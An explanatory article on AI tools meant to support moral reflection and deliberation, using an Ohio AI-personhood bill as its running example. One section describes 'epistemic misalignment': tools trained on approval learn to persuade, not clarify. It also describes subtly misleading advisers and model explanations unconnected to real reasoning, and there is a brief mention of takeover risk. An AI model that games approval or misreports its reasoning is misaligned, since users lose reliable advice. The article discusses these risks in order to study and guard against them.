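# AI tools for wisdom, reflection and philosophical deliberation

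## What are AI tools for wisdom and reflection?

AI tools for wisdom and reflection are computer systems that help people think about values and other hard questions whose answers can't be looked up. Some prepare background for a decision or ask people about their reasons. Others give moral advice, help a group find common ground, or attempt philosophical work on their own. Nearly all of them run on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. Many exist only as prototypes or written proposals.

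### A decision without an agreed answer

Whether to pass the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is a good example of the decisions these tools are for. The bill, which Representative Claggett introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar them from legal personhood. Sentience is the capacity to feel, including pleasure and pain. The bill would also stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors, and would make a system's user or owner responsible for any harm it causes. Kentucky may face a similar choice. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill there.

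A committee member who wants to vote the right way on the Ohio bill can easily find confident advice. Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs are not conscious and do not feel or suffer. He is attacking the position of the AI company Anthropic, which has written that it does not know whether its model Claude is a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally. Waiting for the experts to agree may not help either, since *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* predicts a long period of sharp disagreement among both specialists and the public.

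A search engine would give the committee member documents such as the text of the bill, news reports, Suleyman's essay and papers on consciousness. The member would have to know what to search for, read the results and work out which authors to trust.

An ordinary chatbot would write an answer. It would probably summarise the main theories of consciousness, list some arguments on each side and take follow-up questions. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who already talk through ethical dilemmas and moral decisions with chatbots. But the answer depends heavily on the request. A member who types "arguments for H.B. 469" will get arguments for H.B. 469, and the conversation may never reach what the member cares about or what would change their mind.

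Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several purpose-built tools. One, "deep briefing", would begin with a short conversation about the decision and what matters to the user. It would then look up precedents, identify who has a stake in the outcome, flag what is uncertain, and let the user change an assumption and rerun the analysis. The committee member might learn how the law came to treat corporations as persons, then see how the case for the bill would change if a future AI system turned out to be sentient. Another tool, "reflection scaffolding", would be a coach that lets the user do most of the talking and interjects with a question or an objection. It might ask whether the member would still vote yes if the bill dropped the word "nonsentient" but kept the ban on personhood.

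Chatbots and dedicated tools overlap, and both can run on the same language model. They differ in the instructions the model receives, the information it can access, the interface, and what their makers count as success. Forethought, for example, wants its tools to lead to decisions that people still endorse on later reflection, rather than answers they like immediately.

### Basic terms

In this field, "epistemics" means how well a person, group or society forms beliefs. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two kinds of "AI for epistemics" work: making AI systems' answers more truthful, and building tools that help users think better. Reflection tools mostly belong to the second kind, though they deal with choices as well as beliefs.

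Wisdom is harder to define. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the 2024 announcement of a contest run with the research group AI Impacts, Cotton-Barratt gives a working definition of it as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". A plan is smart but not wise when each step follows cleverly from the one before, but the plan as a whole ends up working against its purpose. Claggett told News From The States that courts must be able to hold a human responsible instead of a machine that somebody hid behind. A law with that purpose could fail if a series of amendments, each reasonable alone, narrowed the definition of "owner" until the law held nobody responsible.

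Cotton-Barratt also counts it as wisdom to notice that an old set of categories has a bad assumption built into it. The Ohio bill may contain such an assumption, since it refers to "an AI system" as though it were clear how to count them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that the relevant subject might be a single thread of conversation. If so, one widely used model could amount to millions of moral patients. The working definition does not settle what counts as an error, which is much of what people are arguing about on AI personhood.

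Cotton-Barratt uses "philosophy" to mean trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. Anyone who wants to build a machine that does philosophy well needs at least a rough metaphilosophy to say what "well" means.

The term "considered judgment" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains it as a judgment that a person makes with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the result. For example, a legislator whose largest donor sells AI systems would have trouble meeting the last condition when judging AI policy. More loosely, the term means a view that someone still holds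 after weighing the relevant facts, reasons and objections.

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose the committee member is sure that tormenting a dog wrongs the dog and that scrapping a calculator wrongs nobody. One principle that fits both judgments is sentientism, the view that only beings that can feel pleasure or suffering have moral standing. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a difficult case for this view, an imaginary "Vulcan" that is conscious but feels neither pleasure nor suffering. Sentientism implies that the Vulcan has no moral standing. If the member cannot accept this, they must revise the principle, perhaps by extending moral standing to every conscious being. If they find sentientism too convincing to give up, they must accept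 the odd conclusion about the Vulcan. They then consider further cases and make further revisions.

Philosophers call reflective equilibrium "narrow" when a person only makes their initial opinions consistent, and "wide" when they have also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. Ideally, they would consider all of these, but Rawls doubted that anyone could. A machine that produces arguments on demand could help a person consider more of them. It could not complete the process for that person because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, principles and theories affect the result only if the person deliberating comes to accept them.

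### Five things the tools do

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI tools for wisdom and reflection by who takes part in the conversation, separating platforms for many users, one-to-one systems, and hybrids of the two. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how much of a moral decision the machine makes. Classifying them by function covers both concerns and also includes systems that do philosophy with no user in the conversation.

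| What the tool does | What it would do about the Ohio bill | What the committee member would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts and considerations | Set out theories of consciousness, legal precedents and likely effects | Decide what matters, weigh it and vote |
| Questions the user | Ask for the member's reasons and raise objections | Give reasons, answer objections and vote |
| Advises | Recommend a vote that fits the member's stated principles | Choose the principles, then accept or reject the advice |
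| Mediates between people | Draft a text that supporters and opponents might both accept | Argue a side, criticise the draft and vote on it |
| Carries out the inquiry | Develop and defend a theory of what gives a being moral standing | Judge whether to rely on the theory |

Deep briefing and "ambient superforecasting" both belong in the top row. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes ambient superforecasting. A user would type in a question about the future, as if into a search engine, and get back a probability as good as a superforecaster's. A superforecaster is a person with an exceptional record of predicting events.

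The tools that question people take Socrates as their model. The philosophers Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020, and Galatolo and colleagues describe its purpose as reasoning with users so that users can make their own informed moral decisions. The "reflectors" in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) prompt people to examine their own views before they meet as a group. CONSIDER, a prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built at Oxford, presents users with a serious version of the opposing opinion. Its goal is to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they move towards the other side.

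Philosophers call a system that gives moral advice or supports moral reasoning an artificial moral advisor, or sometimes an artificial moral assistant. In one well-known design, by Giubilini and Savulescu, users provide their own moral principles and the system recommends the action that best fits those principles. More ambitious proposals would have the machine make the moral judgment for the person. Galatolo and colleagues call this "exhaustive" enhancement, and they call enhancement that only assists "auxiliary". *AI as IA* (2025) points out that if very capable moral advisors become possible, similar advisors could probably also help with prudence, meaning choices about a person's own interests.

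AI tools can also mediate discussions between people. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to draft a statement of a group's collective view and refine it over several rounds while preserving the minority's criticisms. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes more modest roles. An AI could prepare participants individually before they meet, help a human mediator, or find sources when someone disputes a factual claim.

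The most speculative systems would do philosophy themselves. Cotton-Barratt asked in the announcement which kinds of philosophy language models are equipped to produce, and whether researchers could build a "science of philosophy" by testing models on questions that are new to them while withholding the answers.

People do less of the thinking as they move down much of this list. A committee member who receives a briefing still does all of the weighing, while one who receives a finished theory of moral standing only has to decide whether to trust it. Mediation doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because people still argue and vote while the machine does the drafting. A product can also move from one row to another. For example, a user who tires of a Socratic assistant's questions may turn it into an advisor mid-conversation by typing "just tell me what to do".

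### Questions of fact and questions of value

The Ohio bill puts two questions to a single vote. The first, whether AI systems are sentient, is a question of fact about what those systems are like. The second, whether the law should treat them as persons, is a question of value about what matters and how people ought to act.

Some questions of fact are answered by a known date. For example, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) made a prediction in November that anyone can check after the legislature's December deadline. The question of whether AI is sentient has no such date, and different theories of consciousness point to different signs of it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* adds that serious doubts remain about applying those signs to AI at all. Evidence still bears on the question, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* offers a Bayesian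 framework that starts with probabilities for the competing positions and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Its stated aim is to make the disagreement tractable, and it leaves open which theory is right.

Evidence of this kind cannot settle the other half of the vote. The usual reason, which Knight gives in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, is that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Some philosophers still believe that moral questions have correct answers, but even if they are right, no instrument exists for measuring those answers.

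The debate over AI personhood is about more than whether AI systems are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for AI. They think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious, and they argue that even if the systems were, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness to support personhood. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never had any experience. A perfect test for consciousness would therefore not settle this disagreement. Nor would it answer Claggett, who told News From The States that humans differ fundamentally from any synthetic intelligence, however well developed, because God made them in his image.

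People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Bales and Gabriel (2026) suggest in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* that deliberation might lead people who still disagree about consciousness to agree on policies for AI systems. For instance, supporters and opponents of the sentience clause might both want the owner to pay when an AI system causes damage.

The distinction matters for tool design because developers can check only some outputs against ground truth, an independent answer. They can compare the predictions of different versions of a forecasting system with what later happened, and use the results to train the next one. Forethought says AI has become so good at writing software partly because ground truth is readily available, since a program either works or fails. An account of moral standing has no comparable check. Forethought gives the example of a conceptual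 clarification, which may clarify a problem or only feel satisfying. People are poor at telling the difference on the spot, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to persuade them rather than clarify the problem.

Designers have no answer to check these tools against, so they have to choose a substitute measure, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues show how much these measures vary. Some chatbots are designed to move users towards the middle of an opinion scale. The Habermas Machine is designed to produce statements that a group will endorse, and moral advisors are designed to improve individual reasoning. A system could do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

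Every choice of this sort has some moral content, including the choice to defer to the user. An advisor that applies whatever principles people give it will help a cruel person be consistently cruel. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the principles a user may enter must have limits, and Galatolo and colleagues reply that setting those limits already means taking a position on right and wrong. Forecasting tools don't have this problem, because the later event shows which forecast was better, whatever the user's values are.

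A good record on facts is thus weak evidence of skill with values, and a single answer from a language model can contain both factual claims and value judgments. The committee member might read that Ohio's bill will probably fail and that AI systems have no interests worth protecting, both in the same confident tone. The tool's past forecasts are a reason to believe only the first claim.

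## Why try to speed up these tools ahead of other AI?

The main argument for building reflection tools early starts from the possibility that AI will become very good at forecasting while it is still unreliable on ethics, where developers have no ground truth to train it on. The argument is a case of differential development, which means deliberately advancing some technologies ahead of others because the order matters. For example, if companies are going to run millions of AI systems that might be able to suffer, it would be better to have good ways of thinking about those systems' moral standing before they exist than twenty years later.

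The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will confront people with many more decisions in which a mistake would be very costly or permanent.
2. AI improves fastest at tasks where somebody can check the output.
3. Judgment about values is hard to check.
4. Technology will therefore advance faster than the judgment people need to handle it, unless someone deliberately speeds up the judgment.
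5. The first tools that people widely adopt will shape which tools they trust later, so the work should begin soon.

### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has written for years about AI safety and metaphilosophy. He fears that if wrong philosophical ideas guide a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, most of the future's potential value will be lost.

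*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. Dai thinks it may work on any problem, but that it is very slow. People have spent thousands of years on some questions without reaching a final answer. Unlike a mathematical debate, which a proof can end, a philosophical debate can always continue with another counterargument, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle it. Dai compares this to a theoretical computer that can edit its earlier outputs. The computer may eventually reach the right answer and stop editing, but nobody looking at the output at a given time can tell whether that has happened yet.

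Dai explains why training AI on the work of good philosophers might fail. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing as a person in ways that affect how one does both from then on. Developers might manage to train a model to evaluate arguments, and could then search for the arguments it scores highest. But there is little training data on how people come up with new philosophical ideas, and the change in the person is invisible. A legislator who has spent a week on the moral standing of AI may care about different things the following week, and no transcript would show why. Dai allows that a system with only the evaluating part could turn out well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it would.

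Dai added an analogy in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time produced impressive landscapes but drew people with six fingers. Good pictures of hands were scarce in the training data, but Dai expected developers to solve the problem eventually, because anyone can spot a bad hand, hand anatomy is well understood, and companies can take more photographs. AI-generated hands later got much better. Dai argues that good data is also scarce in philosophy, but that philosophy has none of the features that made the problem with hands solvable.

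One commenter asked why AI wouldn't become good at philosophy by default, through training on the existing literature and on human feedback. The commenter added that people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and would not hand decisions over to it, just as nobody would employ AI as a mathematician if they thought it was bad at maths. But people can discover that an AI is bad at maths by checking its proofs, and it is disputed whether they can check its philosophy the same way. The commenter anticipated this reply and made a better objection, which is that economic policies can also look good and be bad, so researchers should work on the general problem of training AI where people are poor judges rather than single out philosophy.

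Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but might not recover if technology let them make their current values permanent and many chose to do so, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. He answered many of the commenter's other questions only by saying that he was uncertain, and that the uncertainty "leaves a lot of room for risk". This is enough to justify some research, though it does not show that the danger is likely.

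Besides building tools, another possible response to Dai's argument that technology is outrunning judgment is to slow the technology down. In a discussion with Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described his "plan A" as pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence. Dai has described trying to solve metaphilosophy as a small chance of a high return.

### Decisions that people can't afford to get wrong

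The Ohio bill and the one planned in Kentucky are early examples of decisions that nobody would face without AI. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), expects many more. AI will eventually do much of society's work of finding facts, making forecasts and passing on information, so its quality will affect nearly every important choice. Finnveden thinks most of the risk that AI takes over from humans comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want a takeover, but many underestimate the danger. Believing that people would have well-calibrated views about the risk would more than halve Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover.

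A tool that improves people's planning will also help a swindler plan a fraud. But when almost everyone wants to avoid a disaster, clearer thinking should help many more people prevent it than cause it. This argument is weaker when interests conflict. Two companies racing to control a technology could both see the situation clearly and still harm everyone else. Forethought concedes that whoever has the best tools might turn an information advantage into money or political power and use it to stay ahead. For this reason, Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time.

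It is less clear how soon institutions will face the hard decisions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, institutions will have more time to improve how they make decisions. Institutions would still have to use that time, and Kapoor et al. call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

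### How far judgment lags behind mathematics

Evidence that AI improves fastest at checkable tasks became much stronger in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

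The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on fewer than one in ten. This is still an extraordinary result in mathematics, because checking separates the proofs from the failures. A system that produced one sound theory of moral standing for every ten unsound ones would be of little use to a legislator who couldn't tell them apart.

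Progress on a set of unfamiliar computer games called ARC-AGI-3 was just as fast. The trade publication R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Results on judgment look very different. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. Since nobody knows in advance which proposals will succeed, it used experienced researchers' opinions as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

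At first, the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that another human researcher would match the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two other new models scored near chance.

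The size of the gap is uncertain. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared answers to different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in those cases models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. They think future models could close the gap. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

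The study's more important lesson may be how little the experts agreed before the discussions and filtering. The final 92 pairs are the cases where people are surest of the answer. On harder cases, a developer would have little idea what to train a model towards. Even on these 92, a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

Other tests suggest that AI lacks research judgment only in some areas. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at choosing which experiments to run when the experiments return a score. Models do worse when the result is less immediate. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right topics but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on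 to use. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly don't choose better questions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and these results fit that description. But none of the tests measures judgment about values. Choosing a research project is a proxy that favors AI, since most research projects eventually succeed or fail. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with three benchmarks for the kind of argument that philosophers use.

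How far AI lags at philosophy also depends on what philosophy is for. If the aim is to clarify language and expose confusions, as Wittgenstein thought, language models may already be close to the best humans, because companies train them heavily to edit and criticise text. Dai is concerned with building correct general theories, where the models are further behind. AI could speed up that work too. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI's effect on philosophy could be comparable to the advent of writing. But judgment would still fall behind if AI sped up technology more than philosophy.

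### What to speed up

"Better judgment" is too vague a goal for a research programme. Finnveden makes it more precise with three comparisons.

The first compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. If an AI could argue equally well for and against the Ohio bill's claim that AI systems are not sentient, a legislator's change of mind after talking to it would be no evidence of which side is right. Finnveden cites a test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods.

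Finnveden also distinguishes between understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy, and building new technology, which includes programming, biological research and robotics. He gives four reasons why progress in one may not bring equal progress in the other. Builders usually get better feedback from experiments, can more often use precise mathematical models, and have less political bias to correct for. They can also divide the work into specialised parts, whereas understanding often means combining messy information from many fields. There are exceptions to all four, and Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that the world would be safer if understanding came first.

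The last comparison is between the knowledge developers can get out of an AI and the knowledge the AI can use for its own goals. Suppose a company trains a system to predict share prices. The system might form excellent hypotheses about the economy, but the company would see only its price predictions. The company could not apply what else the system had learned to other problems, and if the system's goals were bad, its abilities could surprise people.

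In each comparison, the less desirable side is easier to measure. For example, a developer can more easily count the people an AI persuaded than the people it persuaded of something true. Ordinary commercial training will therefore tend to favour the less desirable side unless someone works on better measures.

The most serious practical objection is that companies will improve general models anyway, and the new models will make purpose-built tools obsolete. Finnveden largely accepts this and proposes two tests for finding work that will last. The first draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A forecasting tool with hand-written steps may help for a year, until a new model does better without them. A way to generate and resolve thousands of forecasting questions automatically becomes more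 useful as computing power gets cheaper. The second test is whether industry already has a strong incentive to solve the problem, as it does with making AI agents more capable, in which case others will do it better.

A prompt that makes a chatbot ask Socratic questions would probably fail both tests, since any company could copy it and the next model might not need it. Experiments on which kinds of question lead people towards the truth would do better, because developers could use the results to train later models.

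Commercial demand may also produce some of what reflection tools are meant to provide. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz writes that people feel they have enough artificial intelligence and "could go for some artificial wisdom". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to prioritise making the models "nice to work with". That priority should fix the misunderstandings, but it gives the company no particular reason to build a model that tells users when a principle they favour has an ugly consequence.

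### What changes when AI builds the tools

Finnveden wrote in 2024, when the quality of the underlying models was the main limit on what a tool could do. Forethought wrote in 2026 that a bigger limit now is that nobody has put in the development work. Current models could support useful tools that don't exist yet.

Forethought expects this to change again as AI takes over more of the design, programming and experiments. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly, and the scarce things would be computing power, adoption and ground truth. Scarce computing power favours rich companies and governments. Adoption matters because a good tool does nothing if the people who need it don't use or trust it. As for ground truth, developers can make a reflection tool useful by relying on the underlying model's general good sense, but to make it excellent they would usually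 have to ask people to judge its answers. Those people wouldn't work faster as AI sped up, so they would account for a growing share of the cost.

This weakens the case for doing some work now, since there is little point in spending two years on software that an AI could write in an afternoon in 2028. But it strengthens the case for work that has to happen at human speed, such as collecting people's judgments about what a wise decision looks like, or recording how researchers talk through a problem. Finnveden makes a similar point about experiments. Developers can train a model on only old data and ask it to predict events that have since happened. Human volunteers already know how those events turned out, so studies of how AI advice affects people's forecasts have to ask about future events and wait for them to happen.

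Fast, automated progress could also make the order in which capabilities arrive matter more. If a few months of AI research produced what used to take a decade, a short delay in developing tools for thinking would leave people facing many new technologies without those tools. Forethought therefore argues for serious investment before the tools become trivially cheap.

### Tools that mislead without anyone noticing

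The argument for speeding up these tools assumes that people can't check judgment about values. If so, they also can't easily check whether a tool is improving that judgment, which makes the argument's conclusion harder to defend.

Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the danger that a tool steers its users' thinking away from the truth without their noticing. This could happen without any bad intent. For example, a tool trained on users' approval could get better at winning approval without getting better at the good thinking that approval was supposed to measure, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Forethought imagines subtly bad advice leading people to hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat ones that are.

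Using another AI to judge the answers raises the same problem, because someone then has to know whether the judge is sound. Forethought hopes researchers can find training methods in which small errors shrink with each round instead of growing, but admits it has no clear picture of the solution.

Finnveden suggests using forecasts to test ways of reasoning. Researchers can check enough predictions about the next year to learn which kinds of reasoning do well. Understandable lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed, might then guide predictions about the distant future, which nobody can check in time. Researchers could also instruct an AI adviser to mislead people as subtly as possible and see whether people notice. If the adviser succeeded, people would have reason to distrust AI advice on questions they can't check. Both ideas are practical, though it is unclear how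 much of what people learned about forecasting would apply to values.

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an entry in the 2024 essay contest on automating wisdom, tentatively draws the more drastic conclusion that AIs should not be made wise, which it defines as being able to form good views intuitively. It argues that intuitions are hard to justify, so people would have to take a wiser AI's advice on faith. The essay favors a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher, which would start from shared moral intuitions and work out their implications in steps anyone can check, over a "Dalai Lama AI" full of insights that nobody can verify. One reader replied that they held the exact opposite position.

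The essay makes a good case against tools that hand down verdicts, but the case is weaker against a briefing or a Socratic assistant, which either sets out the reasoning for inspection or leaves it to the user. Visible reasoning isn't a complete safeguard, though. As the essay notes, people often invent reasons for a view after forming it, and a language model's explanation may have just as little to do with how it reached its answer. The essay's solution therefore depends on training AI to report its reasoning truthfully, which developers can't yet guarantee.

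### The case for starting now

Even if good tools matter, people could wait for better models before building them. Finnveden argues against waiting based on how early choices affect later ones, but calls these reasons less solid than the reasons for thinking the subject is important.

One reason is that people need reasonably good judgment to recognise a method that would improve it. Groups that start with good judgment may therefore keep improving, while others may not see what they are missing. Another reason is that people are more willing to accept a method before they know what it will conclude. Supporters and opponents of the Ohio bill might agree today on a fair procedure for judging whether an AI system is sentient, because each side expects the procedure to prove it right. Agreeing would be much harder once one side knew it would lose.

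Early adoption also risks trust lock-in, where a tool that doesn't deserve its users' trust keeps it because it came first. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that if careful developers hold back, careless ones may get there instead. It is more cautious about AI that does conceptual research, because it worries that people may adopt these tools too easily, before anyone has a good way to tell whether they help. For such tools, the argument supports early work on evaluation more strongly than early release.

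## Who is funding and building them?

Philanthropic programmes, most of them small, pay for much of the work on reflection tools. They began with essay prizes in 2024 and have since moved to grants for prototypes. Only a few of the projects they support help people examine their values. Many more check facts, help with reasoning in general, or test how AI models behave.

### The 2024 essay competition

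The contest Cotton-Barratt announced in 2024 drew 90 entries and paid out $25,000. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes the judges' criticisms as well as their praise, which shows how unsettled the winning ideas were.

Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 for essays that distinguish two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through alternatives on the spot. Amortised optimisation means applying solutions already learned from experience, such as a good arrow design handed down through a craft tradition. Laine argues that much of wisdom is amortised, and that it matters less when the world changes quickly, as it may with AI. AI could help by simulating unfamiliar situations, but Laine thinks it would struggle to correct a strategy that rests on the wrong paradigm.

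One of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, objected that people also inherit superstitions. An arrow-maker who knows that a design came from generations of trial and error has a good reason to keep it, while one who copies it blindly may just be lucky. Manley thinks the wisdom lies in reasoning explicitly about when to trust tradition. He recommended reading *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* as a counterbalance to Laine's essays.

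Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for trying to define philosophy and wisdom precisely enough to automate them. Ruthenis defines philosophy as deriving new "ontologies", or ways of dividing reality into parts to study separately. An example would be deciding whether to count AI systems by model or by conversation. Ruthenis defines wisdom as rules of thumb about other rules of thumb, which predict what will happen in the real world if someone relies on a given way of planning. Manley replied that theoretical physicists choose ontologies too, so the definition captures only one thing philosophers do. Two other judges urged people to read the essay critically.

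Chris Leong won $4,000 for comparing four ways to make an AI wise:

- train it to imitate people whom the developers consider wise;
- optimise it directly, using human demonstrations and feedback;
- work out what wisdom is, then build a system that advises according to those principles;
- give decision-makers a stock of wise principles and anecdotes, and hope that some of them help.

Leong originally favoured imitation. The judge Linh Chi Nguyen was not convinced by the argument for imitation and found the comparison more useful. In a companion essay, Leong suggested that a "wisdom explosion", analogous to an intelligence explosion, is plausible and may be worth aiming for.

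Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for *Should we just be building more datasets?*, a natural question if good training data for philosophy is scarce, as Dai argues.

Nguyen had reservations about rewarding such foundational work because it would take a long time to have any practical effect. The programmes that followed mostly paid people to build things.

### A hackathon and a fellowship

In 2025 Manifund, a funding platform, and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, ran a one-day event for building prototypes. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, about 40 participants had eight hours to build. The judges assessed nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000.

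Two of the winners dealt with factual claims. Panda Smith and Charlie George tried using language models to search 100 scientific papers for errors serious enough to justify retraction. Campbell Hutcheson built Symphronesis, which highlights the passages of a forum post that commenters dispute.

David Nachman's winning entry, Squaretable, came closer to reflection on values. A language model helps the user list the options and the factors that matter, and suggests a score for each option on each factor. The app multiplies each score by the factor's weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose a legislator gives clear liability a weight of 5 and avoiding the mistreatment of AI systems a weight of 3. If the Ohio bill scores 8 and 2 on these factors, its total is 46, while an amended bill that scores 7 and 6 gets 53. If the legislator lowers the second weight to 1, the original bill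 wins by 42 to 41. The app makes it easy to see how the weights affect the result, but it can't show which weights are right. Nachman was also unimpressed by the scores that the language model suggested.

The organisers said they saw no clear path from the prototypes to products that people would use, and thought that judging by live demonstrations had rewarded showmanship. Two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, and the organisers found fewer newcomers than they had hoped. In an opening speech, Elicit's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had asked how to tell a tool that improves people's thinking from one that is just fun to play with, a harder problem that an eight-hour event could not resolve.

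The Future of Life Foundation, which develops and incubates projects meant to reduce large-scale risks, ran a 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* from July 14 to October 3, 2025. It paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 and offered office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to explore possible applications, build prototypes, and present their work to potential funders at the end. According to the announcement, the fellowship aimed to produce tools for "coordination and epistemics", meant to keep leaders from misunderstanding the situation or failing to act together as AI advances.

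Several of the fellows' projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter. The foundation was considering more fellowships but had not decided, according to the same reply.

FLF's 2026 contest, announced in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, offered about $200,000 in prizes for AI-assisted methods of investigating three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. Entries were due by July 19. The methods had to take in messy evidence, record how the claims relate to one another, and help people assess what to believe. Such a tool might be useful for the COVID-19 question, on which six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence reached results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

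These questions are difficult but factual. The foundation's wider plans have a similar emphasis. Sourbut's page for prospective research fellows, *Oliver Sourbut*, lists possible projects on shared knowledge, coordination, foresight, and laws for a society with many AI agents. None is mainly about helping people work out what they value.

### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, planned to award about $8–10 million in grants. Its *Request for Proposals* invited projects on "AI for forecasting" and "AI for sound reasoning", with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years.

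The forecasting half covered systems that predict events, explain their predictions, or break a vague question into forecastable parts. The reasoning half covered fact-checkers, tools that find weak points in an argument, and "arbitrators" that help opposing sides communicate. It also covered tests of whether models answer truthfully, accurately report their own limits, and stay consistent when a user rephrases a question. Coefficient Giving expected to fund more forecasting projects because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted in that area.

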